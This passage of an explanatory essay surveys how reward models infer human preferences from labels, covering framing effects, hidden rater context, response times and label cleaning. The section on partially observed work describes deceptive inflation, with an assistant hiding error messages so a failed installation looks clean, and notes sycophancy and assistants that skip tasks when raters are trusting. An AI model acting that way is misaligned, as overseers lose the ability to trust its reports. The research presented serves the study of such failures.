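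Developers can learn more when a person's answer has consequences. *Constructive Alignment* mentions economic models in which people choose between menus as well as from them. Someone who prefers a fridge with only salad to one with salad and cake reveals something about their desire for cake, since otherwise the extra option could do no harm. A chatbot could offer a similar choice, such as a setting that turns flattery off for a month. A writer who turns the setting on and leaves it on has given better evidence than one who ticks a box in a survey. But this test will miss people who want to change and can't bring themselves to turn the setting on.

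### When the system changes the higher-order preference

Even when a person sincerely endorses a preference and makes sacrifices for it, the system may have caused that endorsement. In the model with Bob, θ covers everything that affects how he judges things, so his preferences about his preferences can change too. After his conversion, he wants conspiracy theories and is glad that he wants them, and he may feel sorry for the man he used to be. A developer who kept only the labels that people endorse would therefore still keep all of Bob's.

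An endorsement question could also miss simpler errors. Most of Wu's participants accepted swapped answers as their own choices, so they might well have confirmed those labels if a developer had asked. If a chatbot asks the questions, as in the moral graph interviews, the system that will learn from people's values also helps put those values into words.

A randomised trial could measure some of this influence. Before people start using a companion chatbot, the developer could ask whether they want to be someone who enjoys its company, and ask again after a month. Suppose 40% say yes at the start in both groups. After a month, the figure is 60% among people who used a very friendly version and 45% among those who used a plain one. The friendliness accounts for about 15 percentage points of the first group's increase. That wouldn't show that the chatbot had manipulated anyone, because some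 people may have discovered that they liked its company and had been wrong to look down on it.

The developer could trust an endorsement only if the person gave it both before and after using the system. This would exclude Bob, who would have said no at the start. It would also exclude the people who had looked down on chatbots and sincerely changed their minds.

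## Whether preferences can be recovered from the data

When a person endorses one of their own preferences, the endorsement is itself behaviour that the developer has to interpret. Even a large amount of data on behaviour may not be enough to work out what the person wants. Economists call this problem identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations. For example, if you know only that two numbers add up to 10, you can't tell what either number is, and hearing the total again won't help. If you also know that one is 4 larger than the other, they must be 7 and 3. A preference is identifiable if enough data, together with some stated assumptions, would leave only one candidate.

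### Why behaviour fits any reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two parts. The reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and habits. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

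Even in the easiest case, where the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, every reward function fits the person's behaviour. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and simply produces that behaviour.

The table gives three explanations of why a rater in the operation case picked answer A, which recommends the operation, over answer B, which sets out the alternatives.

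| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the more valuable answer |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the less valuable answer |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes A out of habit |

The perverse rater has exactly the opposite values to the rational one and always acts against its own values. Minimising the reward function −R is the same as maximising R, so the two will make the same choice in every situation. Asking them what they want won't tell them apart, because answering is also behaviour, and the perverse rater will give the same answer as the rational one.

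The formula behind reward models has the same symmetry. A slightly fuller version of it includes a number k for how reliably the person picks the better answer:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(k × (r_A − r_B))

The rater picks A 73% of the time if k is 1 and A is worth 1 more than B, or if k is −1 and A is worth 1 less than B. Developers assume that k is positive before they look at any labels, which excludes the second possibility from training.

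Choosing the simplest explanation of a rater's behavior does not reliably recover their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Adding little more than two minus signs turns the rational rater's program into the perverse rater's, so the two programs are about equally long. Some of the shortest programs are also useless. One describes a person who values nothing and happens to behave this way, and another describes a person whose only value is doing whatever they do.

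An explanation that separates wants from mistakes has to be longer, because it must describe the mistakes. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless explanations are among the simplest, at least in programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

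In practice, the difficulty is choosing between two plausible explanations of the same feedback. A rater who prefers "90 of 100 survive" to "10 of 100 die" may value soothing language and be choosing sensibly, or she may care only about the facts and be swayed by the wording. Both explanations predict that she will pick the soothing answer next time, but only the first is a reason to train a chatbot to be soothing.

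### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people value or what counts as choosing sensibly, and that observation can't supply them. They call these normative assumptions. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some normative assumptions.

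Ordinary reward models all rely on the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more, which rules out both the perverse rater and the indifferent one. This works well if mistakes are random, but any bias that raters share is counted as a preference. A developer could also assume that people are right about their own mistakes, and discount a choice whenever the person disowns it. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which of two answers to a gambling puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

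Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think his hand is even better because he seems confident. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards here. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards, and nobody can yet read that from a brain.

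Collecting more labels does not remove the need for these assumptions. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, list survey biases that do not shrink as the sample grows, such as a tendency to agree, a tendency to choose the first or last option, and differences between people who respond and people who don't. They argue that making no assumptions about where a sample came from amounts to making a very strong one, that the sample contains everything that matters. They prefer to train systems on explicit principles wherever possible, because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. This avoids inferring preferences from behaviour, but someone still has to choose the principles.

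Economists have the same difficulty even when they assume that everyone has stable preferences and tries to satisfy them. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) complain that researchers often claim to know which policies would best correct people's mistakes, although choice data rarely show both what people want and how far they fall short of getting it.

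A result that Manski proved in 1997 applies to chatbots. Suppose a developer knows that an answer like A would suit 60% of patients and an answer like B would suit 50%, and is considering letting each patient choose. If every patient chooses well, everyone suited by at least one of the answers will get a suitable one, but if every patient chooses badly, only those suited by both will. The developer doesn't know how far the two groups overlap, so the share of patients who get a suitable answer could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Giving everyone A would guarantee 60%. Knowing how many patients each answer suits is therefore not enough to decide whether to let patients choose.

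### Separating wording from preference

A more modest aim is to recover the preferences of people whose choices don't depend on the wording. Bernheim and Rangel's test does this by comparing a person's choices under different wordings, but each rater usually judges a given pair only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) shows how to get useful results when each person sees only one wording.

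Suppose a developer randomly divides raters into two groups. One group sees the answers in wording that favours A, and 60% pick A. The other sees wording that doesn't favour A, and 30% pick A. If nobody reacts against the wording, anyone who picks A when the wording doesn't favour it would also pick A when it does, so 30% of raters pick A under either wording. Similarly, the 40% who pick B when the wording favours A would also pick B when it doesn't. The remaining 30% pick A only when the wording favours it.

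| Type of rater | Wording favours A | Wording doesn't favour A | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | A | A | 30% |
| Always picks B | B | B | 40% |
| Switches | A | B | 30% |

The consistent raters make up 70% of the total, and 30 ÷ 70, or 43%, of them prefer A. In general,

share of consistent raters who prefer A = low share ÷ (low share + 1 − high share)

where the two shares are the proportions who pick A under the less and more favourable wordings. The developer can calculate this without knowing which individual raters are consistent.

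The switchers' preferences are still unknown. If they all prefer B, 30% of raters prefer A, and if they all prefer A, 60% do. The data therefore don't show which answer most raters prefer.

The method needs four assumptions.

- **The wording doesn't change what people want.** If people choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season has changed their preference, so it isn't a frame.
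- **Chance decides who sees which wording.** Otherwise the two groups may differ in other ways. This is easy to arrange with recruited raters.
- **People who choose consistently choose what they prefer.** This fails if someone makes the same mistake every time, like a rater who believes a false survival figure under both wordings.
- **The wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.** A rater who distrusts soothing language and picks A only when it sounds grim would break this assumption.

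The first assumption may be the hardest to defend for a chatbot. An answer's position on the screen is clearly irrelevant to its quality, but its wording is part of what the user receives. Someone may reasonably prefer an answer because it delivers bad news gently. Before using the method, the developer has to decide which differences between answers count as mere presentation, which they can't determine from the labels.

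Results can be badly wrong if the last assumption fails. Suppose 45% of raters pick A under one wording and 40% under the other, so B gets a majority both times. This could happen if 10% always pick A, 25% always pick B, 35% pick whichever answer the wording favors, and 30% pick the other one. If everyone in the last two groups really prefers A, then 75% of raters prefer A, even though it lost both times. Goldin and Reck found this possibility surprising.

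They also suggest ways to learn more about the switchers. One is to change how easily the wording affects people without changing what they want, for example by giving some of them more time. Suppose that with more time, 55% pick A under the favourable wording and 40% under the other. Then 40% always pick A, 45% always pick B and 15% switch. The extra time has made another 15% of raters consistent, and two-thirds of them prefer A. If the remaining switchers are like them, half of all raters prefer A. But the remaining switchers may be different, since they follow the wording even when they have more time to think.

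Goldin and Reck's study of pensions shows why a developer can't assume that switchers resemble everyone else. Some employees had to opt in to a pension plan, while others had to opt out. Most of the consistent employees preferred to join, but those more sensitive to the default tended to be even keener. Discarding the inconsistent choices would have made joining look less popular than it was.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

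In the cases so far, raters could see what they were judging. But an assistant that searches the web or runs programs does much of its work out of sight, and a rater may see only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what can be learned from labels in such cases.

If raters see everything that happened and choose according to the usual formula, enough comparisons will determine the value of every outcome, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. This guarantee fails when raters have to guess what happened. For example, an assistant might install software and show the rater a log from which it can hide error messages. A clean log could then mean that the installation worked, or that it failed and the assistant hid the errors. If the rater thinks success is 80% likely and hidden failure 20% likely, they judge the log by the average value of the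 two outcomes, weighted by those probabilities.

| Value of success | Value of hidden failure | Average value of a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |

The first rater hates hidden failures, the second doesn't mind them, and the third prefers them to success. But if they see only clean logs, all three will give the same labels. Any change that raises the value of success by 1 and lowers the value of hidden failure by 4 leaves the average value of a clean log unchanged. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

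Ordinary training also ignores the rater's uncertainty and gives every clean log a score of 0.6. If a real success is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −1, the rater underestimates the success by 0.4 and overestimates the failure by 1.6. Lang and colleagues use these two errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to the behaviour that is actually best.

**Deceptive inflation** occurs when a system causes raters to overestimate it more on average, so it looks better to them. Hiding error messages is an example. The definition doesn't require the system to intend to deceive.

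**Overjustification** occurs when a system leads raters to underestimate its performance less on average, but gets worse results. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the description leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Whether the assistant learns to write long logs or not to try can depend on how trusting the rater is. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, not trying is worth 0, and a long log that proves success reduces the value by 0.3 because nobody wants to read it. A short log looks the same whether the installation worked or the assistant never tried. If a sceptical rater thinks a short log means success only half the time, it looks worth 0.5, less than the 0.7 for a long log, so the assistant learns to write long logs. If a trusting rater thinks it means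 success 90% of the time, it looks worth 0.9. The assistant can then do best by not trying, since an attempt might fail and print an error.

Lang and colleagues consider cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and training produces behaviour that looks best but isn't. They prove that this behaviour must show at least one of the two failures when compared with any truly best behaviour that doesn't look best. Their experiments use simulated raters in very small worlds, but Wen and colleagues found that hurried readers accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained, which suggests that deceptive inflation can happen with real people.

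### What a model of the rater's beliefs restores

A developer who knew what the rater believed could interpret the labels better. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations where ordinary training never found the best behaviour. When they took the rater's beliefs into account, the system found it in three, though in one of those the labels were still ambiguous and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth simulation, the system kept hiding errors.

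Lang and Forré (2025) develop a more general method in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They mention an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. The approval was good evidence that people liked grasping, so a developer who knew what they believed could have rewarded grasping instead of what the hand did.

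They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether an installation worked and whether any failure was hidden:

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × value of that feature)

rating = sum of (amount the rater believes is present × value of that feature)

If the developer knows the rater's beliefs, each rating gives an equation for the unknown values. In the installation example, let s be the value of success and f the value of hidden failure. The clean log gives 0.8s + 0.2f = 0.6, which has many solutions. The developer then shows the rater a second log with an odd gap. The rater thinks success and hidden failure are equally likely and rates the log 0, so 0.5s + 0.5f = 0. The only solution to both equations is s = 1 and f = −1. A rater who valued hidden failure as much as success would have rated both logs 0.6.

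Neither log showed the rater what had really happened. Raters' beliefs can be wrong, as long as they vary enough. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the model and the ratings together determine the value of everything the system could do. This holds whenever the developer can build every possible combination of actual features by adding and subtracting the combinations that raters believe are present.

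The same method could use the approval of the patient who believed a false claim that 99 of 100 patients survive. It would treat her approval as evidence that she was willing to accept a 1% risk of death, rather than as evidence that she preferred the answer that misled her.

The developer also doesn't need to know the rater's beliefs exactly. Suppose the developer thinks the rater is 75% confident in the clean log, when she is 80% confident. The equations then give 1.2 and −1.2 instead of 1 and −1, which still makes hidden failure much worse than success. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values, as long as no ambiguity remains.

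Finding out what raters believe is the hard part. A rater may approve a clean log because she is confident that the installation worked or because she doesn't mind if it didn't, and her rating is the same in both cases. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, with beliefs in place of biases. The developer could ask raters what they think happened before asking how good it was, or pay a few of them to inspect the full record.

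For complicated tasks, developers can't list all the features people have in mind. Lang and Forré therefore suggest using a model that covers the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. If the covering model is also complete, it can take the true model's place. They propose, but haven't tested, building one from the internal workings of a large AI model, which might contain equivalents of the features people care about.

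### Differences between raters that nobody records

A model of a rater's beliefs helps a developer recover one person's values. But developers usually pool labels from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who gave which label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't available to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, their mood, or the question they thought they were answering.

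A standard reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of answers provably ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

Suppose a third answer, C, just tells the patient to ask a doctor. Sixty raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other forty prefer B to C and C to A.

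| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will score B highest, even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out, A would have scored highest. The result therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the dataset, including answers nobody would want the chatbot to give.

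Borda count also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. If 30 of A's supporters falsely say that they prefer C to B, B wins only 70% of its comparisons with C. B's average falls to 55%, and A ranks first. Most paid raters have little reason to do this, since they don't care which answer wins and may not know what else is in the dataset. An organised group of users who wanted to change the views a chatbot expresses would have more reason to.

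Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, financial aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 point of value from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant then raises value by an average of 1.2 points per student. If the poorer students gained only 1 point, mentioning it would lower value by an average of 0.6 points. But in both cases, 80% of students would choose the answer that leaves it out, so the labels would be identical.

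Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always rank answers by their average value across people using comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. Numerical ratings could recover the average, but only if one person's 10 points mean the same as another's. Counting how strongly people feel could also let a small group with extreme views outweigh everyone else.

Pooling can work if the hidden differences affect every answer in the same way, like random errors that are no larger for one answer than another. The reward model will then usually rank the answers by their average value. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because students' incomes matter much more for one answer than for the other.

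Developers can at least detect that the data hides a difference between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, using an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When they trained on only one kind of judgment, the content of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they mixed the two without labeling them, the figure fell to 53%. A developer who saw a drop like this would know to look for a hidden difference, but would have to find out separately what it was.

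### How long people take to choose

The time a person takes to choose may show how strong their preference is. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proposed using response times this way in 2021. The idea depends on people deciding faster when they think one option is much better than the other.

Suppose a rater's feelings about A and B vary from day to day. On 60% of days she prefers A by 1 point, and on 40% she prefers B by 4 points. She picks A more often, but on average she prefers B by 1 point. A reward model trained only on her choices will score A higher, because its formula assumes that her feelings vary symmetrically around their average. If she takes six seconds to choose when her preference is mild and two when it is strong, her response times reveal the problem, because every choice of B is faster than every choice of A.

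This suggests a cautious rule of judging A at least as good as B on average if A is ahead at every possible time limit. In that case, strong feelings for A are at least as common as equally strong feelings for B. The developer doesn't need to assume anything else about how the rater's feelings vary. In this example neither answer is ahead at every time limit, so the developer can't use the rule to choose between them, but that is better than choosing A by mistake.

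Response times would be harder to use with chatbot answers than with simple choices. Raters comparing two long answers spend most of their time reading, so a slow response doesn't necessarily indicate a weak preference. A careless rater who clicks at once would appear to have a very strong one. The method seems most promising for short answers, where the developer can compare a rater's times with their usual speed.

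### What each kind of data can fix

The entries in the table assume that the developer has as much data of each kind as they could want.

| Data | What it can fix | What it can't fix | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone | What the person would do in the situations observed | Whether they want to do it | None |
| One rater's comparisons, with everything visible | How much better one answer is than another for that rater | Whether either answer is good | Mistakes are random and follow the usual formula |
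| Choices by different people under two wordings | The preferences of people who ignore the wording, and a range for everyone | What the switchers prefer | Goldin and Reck's four assumptions |
| The same choices, with some people given more time | The preferences of people who stop switching when they have time | What the remaining switchers prefer | Extra time changes how people choose, not what they want |
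| Ratings of work that is partly hidden | The average value of what the rater thinks may have happened | The value of each possibility | The rater judges by that average |
| The same ratings, with the rater's beliefs known | The value of each possibility, if the beliefs vary enough | Values that no combination of the ratings can separate | The developer's account of the beliefs is nearly right |
| Pooled comparisons from raters who differ | How often each answer beats the others | How much people care, and who prefers what | Raters answer honestly |
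| Choices with response times | Which answer a rater prefers on average, if one leads at every time limit | The average preference when the lead changes | Stronger preferences produce faster choices |

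## Keeping, dropping and reweighting labels

Even if a developer can't recover exactly what each rater wants, they still have to decide how much each label should influence the reward model. Ordinary training gives every label the same influence. To change that, the developer can give each label a weight, w, and minimise the weighted average of the losses:

weighted loss = sum of (w × −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)) ÷ sum of w

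A weight of 1 keeps a label, a weight of 0 drops it, and anything in between reduces its influence. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick answer A and 27 pick answer B, which gives a reward gap of 1.0. If 40 of the raters who picked A were in a hurry, the developer might count their labels at half weight. A then has 53 effective votes to B's 27, or 66% of the total, and the gap falls to 0.67.

Weights change A's share of a pair's labels only if the people who picked A have a different average weight from the people who picked B. If the developer halves all 100 weights, A still has 73% of the total, but the pair has less influence on the reward model when it is trained on other pairs too.

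### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 70% of raters want answer A, but every rater has a 10% chance of clicking the wrong button. A then gets 90% of the 70% who want it and 10% of the 30% who don't, which makes 66%. In general,

recorded share = error rate + (1 − 2 × error rate) × true share

The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but A still gets the higher reward. Errors like these can't reverse the order unless people click the wrong button more than half the time. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for the errors by solving the equation for the true share.

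Suppose only 40% of raters would prefer a flattering answer on reflection, but another 30% choose it because the flattery sways them in the moment. The flattering answer then gets 70% of the labels. Its score should be 0.41 below the other answer's, but it ends up 0.85 above. If the developer mistakes the effect of flattery for random clicking and corrects for a 10% error rate, the estimated share of raters who prefer the flattering answer rises from 70% to 75%, further from the true 40%. Developers therefore need to know what kind of error the labels contain before choosing how to correct it.

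### How much random error a reward model can absorb

Wu measured the effect of random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Wu then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on versions of the data with different shares of swapped labels. The table gives the smaller model's results on comparisons it hadn't seen.

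| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Pairs on which the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, fell much faster than accuracy as the share of wrong labels grew. It halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Developers usually check accuracy, so they could easily miss this many wrong labels.

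A halved margin is less serious than it sounds, though. Noisier labels make raters' choices harder to predict, and the formula is supposed to produce smaller margins when that happens. If every margin halved, the reward model would still rank all answers the same way, and the developer could get the same chatbot by also halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

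The changed preferences matter more. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model changed its preference on 11% of the test pairs but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. So it went from right to wrong on roughly 6% of pairs and from wrong to right on roughly 5%. Most of these changes were probably on close calls, and some may reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins did little damage to the reward model, while reversing those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs, which raters are also most likely to get wrong. But the experiment reversed all the closest pairs, and raters who can't decide would mislabel only about half of them, so the damage in practice should be milder.

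In a further test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to 200 prompts, and Wu graded the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, picking from more answers brought no improvement, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising. Random scores would rise too, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. But a developer who watched only those scores would think training was going well.

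Large errors do go unnoticed. Wu mentions a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Weighting raters by reliability

When some raters make more mistakes than others, the developer can give the careless ones less weight. If a question has a right answer and raters make their mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability q is

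weight = log(q ÷ (1 − q))

A rater who flips a coin gets a weight of 0, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. Suppose the 90% rater picks A and three 60% raters pick B. A simple majority would choose B, but the weights favour A by 2.20 to 1.22, and A has a 73% probability of being right.

This works well for checking a dose of medicine, but a question of taste has no right answer for q to measure. Developers who estimate q from how often a rater agrees with the others will then give the most weight to the raters with the most ordinary tastes. Weighting raters by their consistency avoids that problem, but Ghafouri and colleagues reported that filtering by consistency changed 18.6% of verdicts, which seems too high, and they didn't show that the new verdicts were better.

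Developers could instead measure how contested each pair is by asking many people about it. If between 30% and 70% of people prefer the first answer, finding that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on how certain the developer wants to be (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*). Most public datasets have only one label for each pair.

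### Letting models decide which labels are wrong

Because repeated human labels are expensive, developers often use models to look for mistakes. Wang and colleagues proposed training several reward models on a dataset and averaging the gap between their scores for the chosen and rejected answers. The developer then treats the labels with the lowest average gaps as errors, since even models trained on those labels tend to score the rejected answer higher.

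In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods, including this one, on four datasets. They cleaned each dataset, trained a language model on the result, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. For the main results they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

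| What happened to suspect data | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Removed if most of six reward models disagreed with the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reversed if most of the six disagreed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Removed only if all six disagreed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Removed if GPT-4o disagreed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
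| Removed unless the prompt was among the 6,000 most complex | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing labels by majority vote gave the best average score on all four datasets. But cleaning often lowered scores. On UltraFeedback, 10 of the 13 methods did worse than leaving the data alone.

Removing a suspect label also usually worked better than reversing it. Five of the methods were tested both ways, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. This makes sense if filters often flag good labels. Suppose a filter flags 100 labels, and 47 of them are wrong. Removing all 100 discards 53 good labels, while reversing them corrects 47 labels but makes the 53 good ones wrong.

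Some of the results are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing those labels and some others raised it to 8.48. Such erratic differences suggest chance plays a large part in each training run.

Some of the benefit of cleaning may also come from choosing better prompts rather than from correcting mistaken labels. The complexity filter does not use the preference labels. Yet when GPT-4o compared answers from models trained on cleaned data with those from a model trained on uncleaned data, the model trained with this filter had the highest share of wins and ties on two of the four datasets.

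Lin and colleagues filter out close calls instead of suspected errors. They train a first reward model on the whole dataset, use it to score both answers in each pair, and discard the pairs with small gaps between the scores. They reason that a single label always treats the chosen answer as if everyone preferred it. That is nearly right if 95% of people would choose the same answer, but badly misleading if only 55% would.

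To check that small gaps mean close calls, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half, and it matched the original human label 83% of the time. Among the 20% with the smallest gaps, its verdicts all agreed on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it matched the human label less than half the time. The chatbots they trained on the filtered data also performed better, although GPT-4 judged those too.

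This filter would protect a reward model from the errors on close pairs that did so much damage in Wu's experiment, but it would also remove the questions that divide people most. The reward model would still score answers to those questions, but it would have to extrapolate from cases where nearly everyone agrees. Learning only from easy pairs seems like a bad way to get a chatbot that handles abortion or euthanasia sensibly.

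### Recording doubt instead of removing it

A developer can keep close calls without treating them as complete victories. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use a soft label, z, which can be any number from 0 to 1:

loss = −z × log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − z) × log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

If z is 1, this is the ordinary loss for a rater who chose A. If z is 0.5, training pulls the two scores together. A developer could set z to 0.7 when 7 of 10 raters pick A, or use intermediate values for answers such as "slightly better". Companies sometimes collect this information and then discard it. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team recorded four degrees of preference, then merged the two strongest and discarded the others.

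The method assumes that soft labels match, on average, the share of the population that prefers A. In tests with a small Llama model, five-level labels raised accuracy on a separate benchmark from 76.7% to 81.0%. But Liu and colleagues generated these labels from another reward model's scores, not from human ratings, in a way that made the assumption true. The experiment therefore shows how much finer labels can help if people use the scale correctly. To make that more likely, the researchers suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

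A rater may click "same" because the two answers seem equally good or because they have no opinion, and developers should treat these cases differently. Suppose 40 raters prefer A, 10 prefer B, and 50 click "same". If those 50 found the answers equally good, each should count as half a vote for A and half for B. A then gets 65% of the votes, and the reward gap is 0.62. If the 50 had no opinion, the developer should drop their labels. A then gets 80% of the remaining votes, and the reward gap is 1.39. If the interface had separate buttons for "equally good" and "no opinion", the developer would know which calculation to use.

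Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep the original label but change how far apart the reward model has to push the scores. They add a margin, m, to the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin is 1 if ten simulated judgments are unanimous, 0 if they split evenly, and 0.6 if they split 8 to 2. A language model supplied the judgments because paying ten people per pair would have cost too much. For testing, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, but hardly changed on prompts with one right answer.

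That is a modest gain on a small test. The formula also doesn't account for which response the simulated judgments favour. If a rater picks A and all ten judgments favour B, the margin is 1, so training reinforces the rater's label as strongly as if all ten had favoured A. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic judgments may misrepresent some users, and that combining judgments by majority can override minority views.

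### Tracing the labels behind a bias

If a developer already knows what is wrong with the reward model, they can look for the labels responsible. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this with a small set of trusted comparisons. For each training label, they estimate

influence = change in error on the trusted set ÷ small increase in the label's weight

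An influence function estimates how each label affects the reward model's performance on the trusted comparisons, because retraining the model once for every label would be too slow. The estimate is based on how each label changes the model's parameters and how sensitive the overall loss is to such changes. A label with a positive influence makes the model worse at the trusted comparisons, so it is a candidate for less weight.

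Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 labels from Anthropic's data. In one version they reversed about 1,000 labels to favour longer answers, and used a trusted set in which the better answer was short and helpful. In another they reversed about 600 labels to favour more sycophantic answers, and used a trusted set in which the better answer was helpful but not sycophantic. The method found the altered labels better than GPT-4o and several standard outlier-detection techniques did. The trusted set for sycophancy had only 171 comparisons, so this kind of check might not need much trusted data.

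They then applied it to the original data, and people who reviewed 100 flagged labels judged 47 of them wrong. Wu notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. At that rate, someone who reviewed 100 randomly chosen labels might have disagreed with 37. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the reviewers and their instructions were different. A review of unflagged labels would make it much clearer whether the flagged ones were wrong unusually often.

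The method also depends entirely on the trusted set. If the labels in that set favor short answers, the method will flag raters who prefer long ones, including those who wanted the extra detail. Min and colleagues also simulate a non-expert who uses influence scores to bring his labels closer to an expert's. This is useful training for someone who checks medical facts, but it would be inappropriate for someone hired to report their own preferences.

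### Adding comparisons instead of removing them

Dropping labels won't help much when the labels are sound but the reward model has learned to reward a feature that correlates with quality instead of quality itself, as it did with the keyword "AI". The developer needs new pairs in which the better response isn't also the one with more of that feature.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to add one of these features, and the study compared which version people preferred with which version reward models scored higher. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

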